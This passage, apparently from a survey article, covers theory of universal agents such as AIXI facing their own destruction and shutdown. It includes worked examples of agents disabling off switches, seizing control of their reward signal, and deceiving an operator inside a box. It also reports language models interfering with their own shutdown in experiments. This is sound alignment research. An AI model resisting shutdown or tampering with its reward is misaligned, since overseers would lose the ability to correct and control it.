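Whether empowerment leads an agent to protect itself also depends on whose options it counts. *Agent-centric learning* proposes measuring an agent's control over its internal representations instead of the outside world, partly because an agent that maximises control over states defined by someone else may specialise in the quirks of that definition. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a related objective, interactivity, for agents that are part of the environment's computation. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) has the AI maximise a fair aggregate of the power of the people around it, and aims for this objective alone to produce corrigibility, the willingness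 to let people correct it. Such an agent would have a reason to keep itself running only while people had more power with it than without it.

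## Whether the agent can foresee the destruction of its own hardware

The survival agent can plan to protect its program because its model of the environment includes that program, whereas AIXI's models do not include AIXI. Each environment AIXI considers is a rule that turns actions into percepts, and the actions come from outside the rule. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which a machine in the environment computes its choices, and none in which crushing that machine would end them. Some critics conclude that an AIXI running on a real computer would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, which they call the anvil problem.

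*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material. AIXI resembles Alexei, and adding a few hypotheses would not turn it into Emmy. Every environment in its class is generated by a program, but no program can compute AIXI, so none of these environments could contain a working AIXI. An approximation on a real computer avoids this problem because it is itself a program, but it still treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment.

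### An ending without a cause

Semimeasure loss only partly solves this problem. AIXI's class contains environments in which percepts stop after an anvil falls on a certain computer, so AIXI can represent the ending, but it has no reason to expect it. Someone who knows that the computer runs the agent can derive the ending from ordinary physics. For AIXI, the rule that percepts stop when the anvil hits the computer must be added to physics, which makes the environment's description longer. If the rule takes 30 bits, the environment that includes it starts with about a billionth of the weight of the same environment without it. As long as no anvil falls, the two environments predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change.

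The class also contains environments in which the percepts continue but the actions stop working. A camera on the wall might keep sending images after the anvil has fallen, while the robot's arm hangs still whatever the agent chooses. Describing such an environment takes another extra clause. The anvil problem is therefore whether ordinary experience can give AIXI evidence for such a clause in time to avoid the anvil.

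### Souls and pain

In conversations with Wyeth, Hutter has insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. People long believed they had an immaterial soul, which is much the same mistake as AIXI's, but they still looked after their bodies.

The obvious objection is that people feel pain. Those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly, for instance by walking on a damaged foot until it becomes septic, although they know as well as anyone that they have bodies. This suggests that pain is responsible for much of what Hutter credits to ordinary good sense in his reply.

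Wyeth answers that designers can give AIXI pain too. They already have to specify its rewards, and sensors in a robot's body could lower the reward whenever something threatens to damage the body. The designers would not need to tell AIXI what its body is. AIXI would receive the signals long before it understood them, and would learn to avoid what causes them. Without such signals, Wyeth adds, engineers would have to keep AIXI from damaging itself until it had learned enough to protect its hardware.

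However, pain deters an agent only as much as the agent expects it to hurt. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and discounts by a factor of 0.99. It expects that dropping the anvil will cause one step of pain, with a reward of 0, and then have a one in ten chance of raising its reward to 1 permanently. The pain lowers the expected value of dropping the anvil by 0.005, while the chance of a higher reward raises it by about 0.05. AIXI therefore drops the anvil, because it hasn't accounted for the destruction of its own hardware.

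### Recomputing its own past actions

Wyeth and Hutter eventually traced their disagreement to a detail in the definition of AIXI. Maximising expected reward from the start determines what AIXI does after every history it could produce itself, but not after a history that includes an action it would never have chosen. Such histories can occur if someone interferes with its hardware.

The usual extension takes the history as it stands and chooses the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to AIXI sitting in an armchair while a foolish friend plays a game. AIXI sees both the buttons and the screen before taking over the controller. It learns nothing new about the rules from the friend's bad moves. Now suppose AIXI is holding a cup, and engineers touch a circuit in its computer so that the arm lets go. The history records the action "drop" followed by the percept of a falling cup. This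 is what physics predicts, so AIXI learns nothing about the connection between the circuit and its actions.

Wyeth proposes a variant, off-policy AIXI, that ignores the recorded actions. It goes through its percepts from the beginning and works out what AIXI would have done at each step:

a*_t = AIXI(a*_1 e_1 … a*_(t−1) e_(t−1))

The agent then treats these recomputed actions as its past. In the example, its history contains the action "hold", followed by a percept in which an engineer touches the circuit and the cup falls. This is evidence about the environment, because "hold" has had the effect of "drop". Wyeth calls such a substitution action corruption. The method needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that there is only one action to recompute. The method does not make the agent harder to approximate in principle, but the approximation takes roughly t times as long to converge at step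 t.

Wyeth proves an equivalence theorem about this variant. Let f be a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the action the agent chose and what has happened so far. Let μ_f be the environment that first applies f to each action it receives and then responds as μ would. The theorem compares two situations:

- Off-policy AIXI acts in μ, and f corrupts its actions on the way.
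- Ordinary AIXI acts in μ_f, and nothing corrupts its actions.

For any given percepts, both agents choose the same actions a*_t, and f turns these into the same executed actions with the same probabilities. Every sequence of percepts therefore has the same probability in both cases, so the expected reward is also the same. This holds for any deterministic policy.

Suppose a strong magnet makes the arm drop the cup a tenth of the time, and each step of holding the cup earns a reward of 1. AIXI with the usual extension believes it can hold the cup perfectly well beside the magnet, because holding has never failed in its recorded history. Off-policy AIXI learns that choosing to hold earns only 0.9 on average there, and can move away.

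If f is computable, μ_f belongs to AIXI's class of environments, and Wyeth concludes that the variant deals optimally with computable corruption. "Optimally" here means as well as AIXI would do in μ_f, so the variant, like AIXI, depends on its prior and tends to stop exploring.

The argument from the theorem to anvils is informal. Before giving the agent powerful actuators, engineers let it learn about the world and interfere harmlessly with its computer. The interference follows the laws of physics, so once the agent has a good model of the world, it needs few extra bits to describe how its computer responds. The resulting hypothesis also applies to events that have not happened yet, and predicts that a falling anvil would interfere with the agent's actions far more than a touch on a circuit, and permanently. The agent then avoids the anvil, although it still has no hypothesis in which its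 choices depend on the computer. It knows only that its body will not carry out those choices unless the computer is intact.

It seems plausible that the agent could foresee the destruction of its hardware after experiencing small, reversible interference with it, but nobody has proved that the agent would generalise from one to the other. A rule that covers only the circuits engineers have touched fits the same evidence, and the prior determines how much weight that rule gets.

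The theorem also covers corrupted actions but not corrupted memories. Off-policy AIXI needs an intact record of its percepts and an exact calculation of its past choices, and a real machine would have neither after a serious accident. Even without an accident, an approximation that received more computing power would find that its earlier choices differed from the ones it now calculates. Wyeth suspects that the approximation might treat these differences as corruption and seek more computing power to reduce them, but has no proof.

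Permanent corruption amounts to a death-state, so whether the agent avoids the anvil depends on the rewards it expects afterwards. If the reward channel would keep delivering the maximum reward after the machine is crushed, an agent that understands the physics has no reason to avoid the anvil.

### An agent that doubts its own influence

An agent that learns how its own computer works may also make the opposite mistake and decide that its choices make no difference. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes an approximate AIXI running on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire for input and one for output. The agent can infer the laws of the surrounding universe, but it needs another 10,000 bits to describe which physical events are the signals on the wires. Two models fit everything it sees. In Model 1, the agent's outputs determine the signals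 on the output wire. In Model 2, the whole universe, including the computer, follows its physical laws, and the agent's outputs have no effect. Model 2 omits the description of how the outputs control the wire, so it is about 10,000 bits shorter and has about 2^10,000 times the weight of Model 1.

Model 2 gives every action the same value, so it has no direct influence on what the agent does. Christiano points out that this does not leave the choice to Model 1, because there are many models of intermediate length. In one, the agent's outputs have no effect unless it sends a certain string of 19 bits, which brings a large reward. Specifying this model takes far fewer than 10,000 extra bits, so it vastly outweighs Model 1. The agent would send the string, receive nothing, and move on to the next string. It would not look after its computer either, since it believes it has no control over what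 happens to the computer. If it somehow accepted Model 1, it would face the anvil problem again, because Model 1 makes the signals on the wire follow the agent's choices whatever state the computer is in.

A commenter replies that the strange models should cancel out, because for every model in which a string brings a reward, there is another in which it brings a penalty. But the cancellation would have to be extremely precise. If the strange models outweigh Model 1 by 9,000 bits, an imbalance of one part in 2^9,000 between the rewards and the penalties would carry as much weight as Model 1.

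A stronger reply is that AIXI's prior requires an environment to predict percepts but not actions, which it receives as inputs. Model 2 has to work out the actions from physics, which no program can do for ideal AIXI. Suppose Model 2 can predict nine binary outputs in ten but has to guess the tenth, and later percepts reveal what the output was. It then loses one bit relative to Model 1 every ten steps, so its 10,000-bit lead is gone after 100,000 steps. Wyeth uses the same reasoning for off-policy AIXI. The agent calculates its own choices exactly, while a physical model predicts them badly, so the hypothesis that its choices matter gains weight whenever the hardware is working properly.

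Christiano considers a version of this escape for approximations, which cannot simulate their surroundings in enough detail to check Model 2, but doubts that it would last. The agent might be able to watch its own hardware at work, and its inference procedure might take into account that an algorithm produces its outputs. A sensible reasoner should also give some fixed probability to the hypothesis that physics accounts for its outputs exactly, even if it cannot verify every one. The problem therefore seems more serious for a computable approximation than for ideal AIXI, because only the approximation runs on hardware that can be destroyed, and Model 2 can be exactly right about it.

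### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its environment is to let one universal mixture predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter study this design, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it fails.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. It shifts weight toward the candidates that best predicted its latest action. When it evaluates a possible action, it conditions its beliefs about the world on having taken that action, as evidential decision theory recommends.

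This makes damage to the agent easy to represent but can distort its choices. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it expects such damage to have many other bad consequences. Suppose joint AIXI gives a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis that it is healthy and goes left 99.9% of the time, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that it is damaged and goes left or right at random. A healthy agent would receive a reward of 0.5 at every step on the left and 1 on the right, and a damaged one always receives 0. When joint AIXI considers going right, its probability of being damaged rises to about 83%, so going right has a value of only 0.17. Going left has a value of almost 0.5. It therefore goes left at every opportunity, only because it believes a healthy agent usually does. Ordinary AIXI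 would not treat its own action as evidence of damage, and would go right.

Joint AIXI can also fail to learn an environment that repeats its actions back to it, if an adversary picks the actions. Ordinary AIXI always gives the resulting percepts a probability at least as large as the prior weight of the repeating environment. The joint mixture has no such minimum, so it lacks the property that AIXI's learning guarantees depend on.

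Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary because joint AIXI does not draw its actions from its own predictions, and they know of no useful guarantee about those actions. It is an open question whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a damaging sequence of actions itself. Normalisation repairs the failure in deterministic environments, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does so in random ones.

The definition has a further consequence for death that Wyeth and Hutter do not discuss. A joint history can stop because the environment fails to return a percept or because the agent fails to produce an action. The second happens when an anvil crushes the computer running the agent. But joint AIXI plans by predicting which percept will follow each possible action. This presupposes that it acts, so its planning excludes any hypothesis on which it could not have acted.

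Suppose that dropping the anvil brings an immediate reward of 1, and that two hypotheses about what follows have equal weight: the agent receives 1 at every later step, or it never acts again. Leaving the anvil alone gives 0.8 at every step. With discount weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, dropping the anvil is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the agent should leave it alone. Joint AIXI values the steps after the first by assuming that it is still acting, which rules out the fatal hypothesis. It therefore calculates a value of 1 and drops the anvil. Normalisation makes this worse, because it also removes the missing probability that comes from absent percepts.

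### Agents that belong to their own hypothesis class

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions with a mixture of programs, but no program can produce those actions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, removed this mismatch by enlarging the class of environments to include ones that can consult a reflective oracle. This hypothetical device reports whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if that machine consults the same oracle.

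A machine could ask the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly p, the threshold in the question. If such a machine asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half.

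With such an oracle, a version of AIXI belongs to the class of machines it reasons about, so it can learn about worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, partly because a program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit. They also see a serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

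This framework cannot represent death as semimeasure loss. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever without an answer. The oracle must divide the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, in any proportion, so the probability of 1 can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* criticises this step as arbitrary because the division does not depend on how simple the hypotheses are. A reflective agent can still believe in death-states, but it can no longer represent death by a program that stops producing output.

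Self-AIXI has partial self-knowledge. It has one set of beliefs about the environment and a separate set about its own policy, and it evaluates an action by predicting how it will behave afterwards. In principle, it could predict that it would do nothing useful after an anvil fell on its hardware, and count the lost reward. But because the two sets of beliefs are independent, learning that falling anvils destroy other electronics does not change its beliefs about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proves that agents with a fixed planning depth, including Self-AIXI, can fail to converge to the best behaviour under some simplicity priors. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that such failures would occur only in exotic cases. The proof builds on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

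The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single set of beliefs about whole universes, which are programs that produce both the agent's actions and its percepts. What such an agent learns about itself is therefore evidence about the world, and vice versa. The simplicity prior gives more weight to universes in which agent and environment share structure, since a program can describe the shared part once. The anvil inference requires this shared structure. One description of physics can cover both the computer and the anvil, so an agent that watched an anvil crush an identical machine would have evidence about what an anvil would do to its own hardware.

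The framework can use reflective oracles, but it also introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which does not fill in missing probability. The missing probability can be assigned to a special symbol meaning that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. This is a strange description of an anvil destroying the agent's hardware, since the rest of the universe continues, but neither the symbol nor semimeasure loss distinguishes the two cases.

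How much the gap affects decisions depends on how the agent plans. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that, so if it predicts that it will stop acting, it can count that as lost reward. A version that plans its whole future replaces those predictions with the best possible actions, and would have the same blind spot as joint AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does not try to resolve such cases, and explicitly excludes the possibility that the environment modifies the agent's policy. Its convergence theorems concern histories that actually occur, so they do not guarantee that an agent never hit by an anvil has correct beliefs about what one would do to it.

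### When the environment computes the agent

Orseau and Ring call any agent outside its environment immortal, and their space-time embedded intelligence gives up the separation completely. The agent is a pattern of bits in the environment, and the environment computes what becomes of it. If π_t is the pattern at step t and ρ gives the probability of each next pattern, the value of a history is

V(π_1 … π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_(t−1)) × [γ_t u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)]

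where the sum runs over all possible patterns π_t, and u is a utility function. The formula contains no separate actions or percepts. The only choice is the designers' choice of the first pattern π_1, which must not exceed a certain length. From then on, the environment does the rest.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, part of which is its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step when the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Small moving patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial pattern is the one whose heart is likely to last longest.

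In this framework, the anvil problem becomes one for the designers, who need a good model ρ of the physics to pick the agent. The agent may not need to foresee anything. If moving away from every approaching shadow is enough to protect the heart, a pattern with only that reflex could be optimal. Orseau and Ring treat self-reference the same way, choosing whichever program does best, whether or not it reasons about itself.

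Critics of the framework object mainly to this generality. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) praises the framework's elegance but similarly concludes that it can express any way of embedding an agent and is not the basis of a solution. Orseau and Ring themselves point out that we know far too little about ρ for our own universe.

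MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that reason about their future selves as an ordinary part of the environment. Using a model based on formal logic, Fallenstein and Soares show that the reasoning of a naive agent of this kind can lead it to postpone an important task for ever.

Orseau and Ring ask what it means for an agent to live and to die, but they do not define death. They say the answer depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins, and that boundary can vanish soon after the first step. The heart may drift away from the cells where it started, and the later patterns π_t are only a window on the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates. If the heart is the measure, the agent dies when the heart's pattern breaks up. But the designers could choose a utility function that counts live cells anywhere on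 the grid. The destruction of the original square would then matter only through its effect on that count, and nothing else in the formula would mark it as a death.

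## What the theorems say about instrumental self-preservation

An agent has an instrumental reason for self-preservation if its end would make it lose something else it values. For example, if a utility function counted live cells anywhere on the grid, a pattern would gain by protecting its original square only if that square helped to keep other cells alive. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that almost every capable agent would have an instrumental reason to preserve itself. The results about death help to show when reward-maximising agents would act on such a reason.

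### When resisting shutdown pays

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, unless its designers take care to prevent this. One of his examples is a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while it is off, so if it chooses its actions by how many games it expects to win, it has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it a fear of being turned off.

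Bostrom later argued more generally that some aims, such as survival, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an aim can help with many goals without agents being likely to pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other things matter too.

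For an agent that maximises expected reward, we can write down what else has to be true. Suppose that resisting lowers the probability of shutdown by q and costs the agent C in lost reward. Let V_on be the value of continuing to run and V_off the value of being off. The agent resists if

q × (V_on − V_off) > C

Omohundro's argument concerns the difference in the brackets. Martin and colleagues link their theorems to this argument and to the "shutdown problem", in which an agent's drive for self-preservation leads it to resist termination. In their theory, V_off is 0 if shutdown ends the agent's percepts, so the agent then loses value by being shut down only if V_on is positive.

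Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 at every step and discounts by a factor of 0.99. Before each reward, there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off for good. The agent can instead spend one step disabling the switch, during which it faces no risk and receives no reward. The values below are discounted totals rather than averages per step, which makes them easier to compare with the reward lost in that one step.

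If the agent leaves the switch alone, its value satisfies V = 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.99V), so V is about 9.6. If it disables the switch, its value is 0.99 × 0.6/0.01 = 59.4. Without any switch, its value would be 60. The agent therefore gives up 0.6 to avoid a loss of about 50.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, including the reward for the step spent on the switch, leaving the switch alone is worth about −6.4 and disabling it −40.6, so the agent leaves it alone. The table also includes a case where life is barely worth living and one where the agent keeps receiving its usual reward while it is off.

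| Reward while running | Reward while disabling the switch | Reward per step when off | Value of leaving the switch | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 59.4 |
| 0.01 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| −0.4 | −1 | 0 | −6.4 | −40.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 60 | 59.4 |

In the last row, shutdown costs the agent nothing, so it has no reason to lose even one step of reward to prevent it.

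With the original rewards, disabling the switch sacrifices so little reward that a shutdown risk of about one in 10,000 per step would be enough to justify it. Impatience weakens the incentive more effectively. With a discount factor below about 0.8, the agent would leave the switch alone despite the 5% risk, because the immediate loss of reward would outweigh the later gain from avoiding shutdown.

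This agent knows its environment, as AIμ does. AIXI would have to estimate the risk, and each step it survived would be evidence that the risk was lower. Suppose an agent initially gives equal probability to a 5% risk per step and no risk, and can't reach the switch for its first 87 steps. If it is still running after that, it no longer considers it worth giving up a step of reward to disable the switch. If the risk was real, the agent had only about a 1% chance of surviving that long.

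The condition also shows why a pure reward maximiser is a worrying case. Thorstad's scruples about robbery would count as part of C, the cost of acting, but a reward maximiser counts harm to other people only if it lowers the reward.

### Taking control of the reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced reward maximiser would try to secure its reward against every threat, including people. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in The Decoder, using the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

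The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so it can't yet tell which its reward depends on. To find out, it can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, and from then on the agent will try to control what the camera sees.

A patient agent would lose little by running this test compared with what it could gain. Suppose the box always shows 0.6, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent gives up one step of reward to run the test. If the reward is the number the camera sees, the agent can afterwards show the camera a 1 at every step. The test is then worth running if the agent assigns this hypothesis a probability above about 1.5%.

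The full argument has six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts on them rationally.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intend, that reward depends on the box.
- It can test the two hypotheses against each other at little cost.
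- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, such as taking control of the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Ring and Orseau had already shown that a reward maximiser uses a delusion box once it is confident enough that the box exists. The first four assumptions explain how an agent might learn this, and the other two lead to the conflict with people. More energy can always reduce the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people will damage the camera, so the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people would have none left for things like growing food.

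The resistance condition explains why the agent would go to such lengths. Once it controls what the camera sees, its reward is 1 at every step, whatever else it does. Building defences therefore loses it no reward, so C is 0 and even a tiny reduction in risk is worth having. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser becomes a survival agent for the same reason. As in that case, lowering every reward by 1 would remove the incentive only if damage to the camera ended the agent's percepts.

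Cohen accepts that several of the assumptions fail for agents that people could build. An agent that has only seen chessboards may be strongly biased towards the intended hypothesis, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a description of a computer that simulates chess and stores the score in its memory. Cohen expects this bias to be weaker in agents that work in the real world, since their models have to describe such machines anyway. The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor doesn't make risky tests.

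The argument also assumes that the agent must infer its goal from its percepts. An agent with fixed aims might instead use its observations only to learn how to achieve them. One critic gives the example of a monk who correctly predicts that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about.

Thorstad objects that advanced systems would understand what people want. In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it answered no and gave moral reasons. But the agent in the 2022 argument could give the same answer. It knows what its designers intended, and it tests the camera because it can get more reward if the reward depends on something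 other than what they intended.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that pursuing any fixed, badly specified objective tends to end in catastrophe once the system is capable enough. They accept that examples of systems exploiting such objectives are mostly harmless so far, and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. But they think these examples are weak evidence about much more capable systems.

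### Counting the reward functions that favour survival

Another line of work doesn't assume a particular goal for the agent. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what the best policy looks like for most reward functions in a given environment. They use Markov decision processes with finitely many states, each with its own reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can't leave.

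They measure an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − g)/g) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here g is the discount factor, V*(s) is the total discounted reward under the best policy, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, which the agent can no longer influence. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The power of the shutdown state is then 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in either, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

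In their theorems, "most" refers to most of the ways of assigning any given reward function's rewards to different states. For example, suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can shut down or stay forever in one of two rooms, and the three rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one out of a hundred assignments.

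In some states, the agent has an action that keeps it where it is. The general result is that, when there are several such states, policies that maximise average reward tend not to end up staying in any particular one. An agent can pass through most such states and leave, but it can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid it altogether. In *Pac-Man*, most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

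This claim differs from the theorems about universal agents because the shutdown state here can have any reward. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards in the example still leaves shutdown best in two of the six assignments, since its reward falls with the others. If shutdown instead ends the percepts, its value stays at 0, so the agent avoids it under all six assignments if the rooms' rewards are positive and seeks it under all six if they are negative.

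The result also leaves out the reward an agent loses by resisting. A one-off loss doesn't change the average reward over an endless future, so C drops out of the condition. For an agent that discounts the future, having more options later may not make up for the immediate loss.

Turner and colleagues limit their theorems to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the full state. They say that designers usually try to choose a good reward function rather than an arbitrary one. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

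Thorstad objects that they offer little argument for that conjecture. In the theorems, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could seek this kind of power to save whales. Avoiding shutdown is also not the same as disempowering humanity. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

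Thorstad also gives a counterexample called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave it. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either designers have an easy way to retire dangerous agents, or we should not draw conclusions about real agents from the number of states. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second conclusion, because a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike.

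That answer undermines the count of states for shutdown, but not the reason shutdown usually leaves an agent worse off. Dividing shutdown into more states would not make it more attractive to a universal agent.

Thorstad's last objection is that the proportion of reward functions that favour survival is not the probability that training will produce an agent that wants to survive. That probability depends on how the training works. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values gives a person who prefers robbery, but this does not mean that the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of bad ways to assign values without making any of them more likely.

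### Agents that care only about the current episode

A short horizon removes much of the incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose the agent with the 5% shutdown risk counts only the rewards in the current episode and does not discount them. With six steps left, it leaves the switch alone, because doing so is worth 3.02 and disabling the switch is worth 3.0. With seven steps left, it disables the switch.

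*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximises the total reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the reward for any remaining steps is 0.

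BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when it has already received all the rewards its objective counts. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it. Whether anyone starts another episode also does not affect that objective, so BoMAI does not resist being switched off between episodes.

BoMAI still has an incentive to keep the operator in the room until the episode ends, because it loses the rewards for the remaining steps if the operator leaves early. If its rewards lay between −1 and 0 and the skipped steps still counted as 0, it would instead have an incentive to get the operator to leave at once.

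For the design to work, BoMAI also has to believe that outside events can't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent might instead suspect its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the one the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that changes the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well.

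The solution is a prior that penalises memory. Each candidate model has limited memory for its calculations during an episode, and every extra cell multiplies the model's weight by a factor β less than 1. A model of the room alone should need fewer cells than one that also tracks how the outside world changes. If β is 1/2, a model that needs 20 more cells starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. BoMAI plans with the single model with the highest weight.

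Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. They support this assumption with data on learning programs for small test environments, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This is fairly weak evidence for a claim about models of the whole world. The guarantee also does not cover how BoMAI behaves before it settles on a harmless model.

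BoMAI is otherwise a capable agent. It learns to collect at least as much reward as a human mentor, and it consults the mentor less and less often. Its answers have to convince the operator, but they are reliably correct only if the operator can recognise mistakes. Cohen and colleagues consider deception through convincing but wrong answers tolerable because people can discover it and try again.

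### Whether trained systems maximise reward

All of these agents maximise reward by definition, but a trained neural network does not. During training, an algorithm changes the network's parameters so that actions which led to high reward become more likely, and the finished network need not contain any representation of reward. Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, has argued for this reason that reward shapes a system's behaviour without becoming its goal.

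Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope point out that the brain learns partly by reinforcement, but most people don't try to maximise its reward signal. Cohen replies that people also have innate drives, so their behaviour doesn't clearly show what reinforcement alone produces.

Cohen's main reply concerns tasks that an agent can't do well without pursuing reward. Suppose a system has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To succeed, it must work out what produces reward in each game and do more of it. A system that has learned to do this is optimising reward deliberately, whatever its deeper motive. This seems right within a game, but it doesn't settle whether the system would give up its other aims to take control of the computer that keeps the score.

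Wyeth (2026) defends AIXI as a guide to modern systems, with reservations. Pretrained language models are fairly close to the black-box predictors the theory assumes, and developers train them further with rewards. But this training produces a policy with no explicit planning step to inspect. Wyeth also accepts that results about AIXI hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all.

Wyeth describes several ways a system trained on reward might later pursue something else. The rewards may stop when training ends, or the system may come to see itself differently as it grows more capable. It may also have learned to pursue something that coincided with reward only until circumstances changed. Wyeth now takes the last two less seriously because developers train these systems on a very wide range of tasks. If a system's abilities carry over to new situations, its pursuit of reward should too.

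That inference is open to doubt. A system with false beliefs about the world tends to fail at whatever it is trying to do, which puts pressure on its beliefs to be accurate. After training ends, there may be no similar pressure on its goals.

One possible test is to teach a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then see which it follows. If further training on reward made models follow the grader more often, that would count against the view that reward only shapes a model's behaviour without becoming its goal. But a model that tries to satisfy its grader on the current task may have a horizon as short as BoMAI's, while the arguments about fortresses and switches require an agent that also seeks rewards that arrive long after the task ends.

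A system that doesn't care about reward may still resist shutdown. Pope has suggested that such a system would want control of its reward button to prevent training from changing its values. The resistance condition also applies to this system, with its actual goals in place of reward. Language models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, but those results alone don't establish which of these motives is responsible.

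Subtracting 1 from every reward can make AIμ seek death, because AIμ adds up its rewards and counts death as 0. Many training methods for language models instead score several complete answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the average. Subtracting 1 from every score also lowers the average by 1, so training produces the same model.

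## Designing agents that seek their own shutdown

For a universal agent that adds up its rewards, subtracting a constant from every reward can make death the best outcome. Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using this as a safety device by giving the agent only negative rewards. Until it found a way to end itself, the agent would work for the least negative rewards available, just as an ordinary agent works for the highest. Once competent enough to end itself, it would do so instead of continuing to improve itself towards superintelligence.

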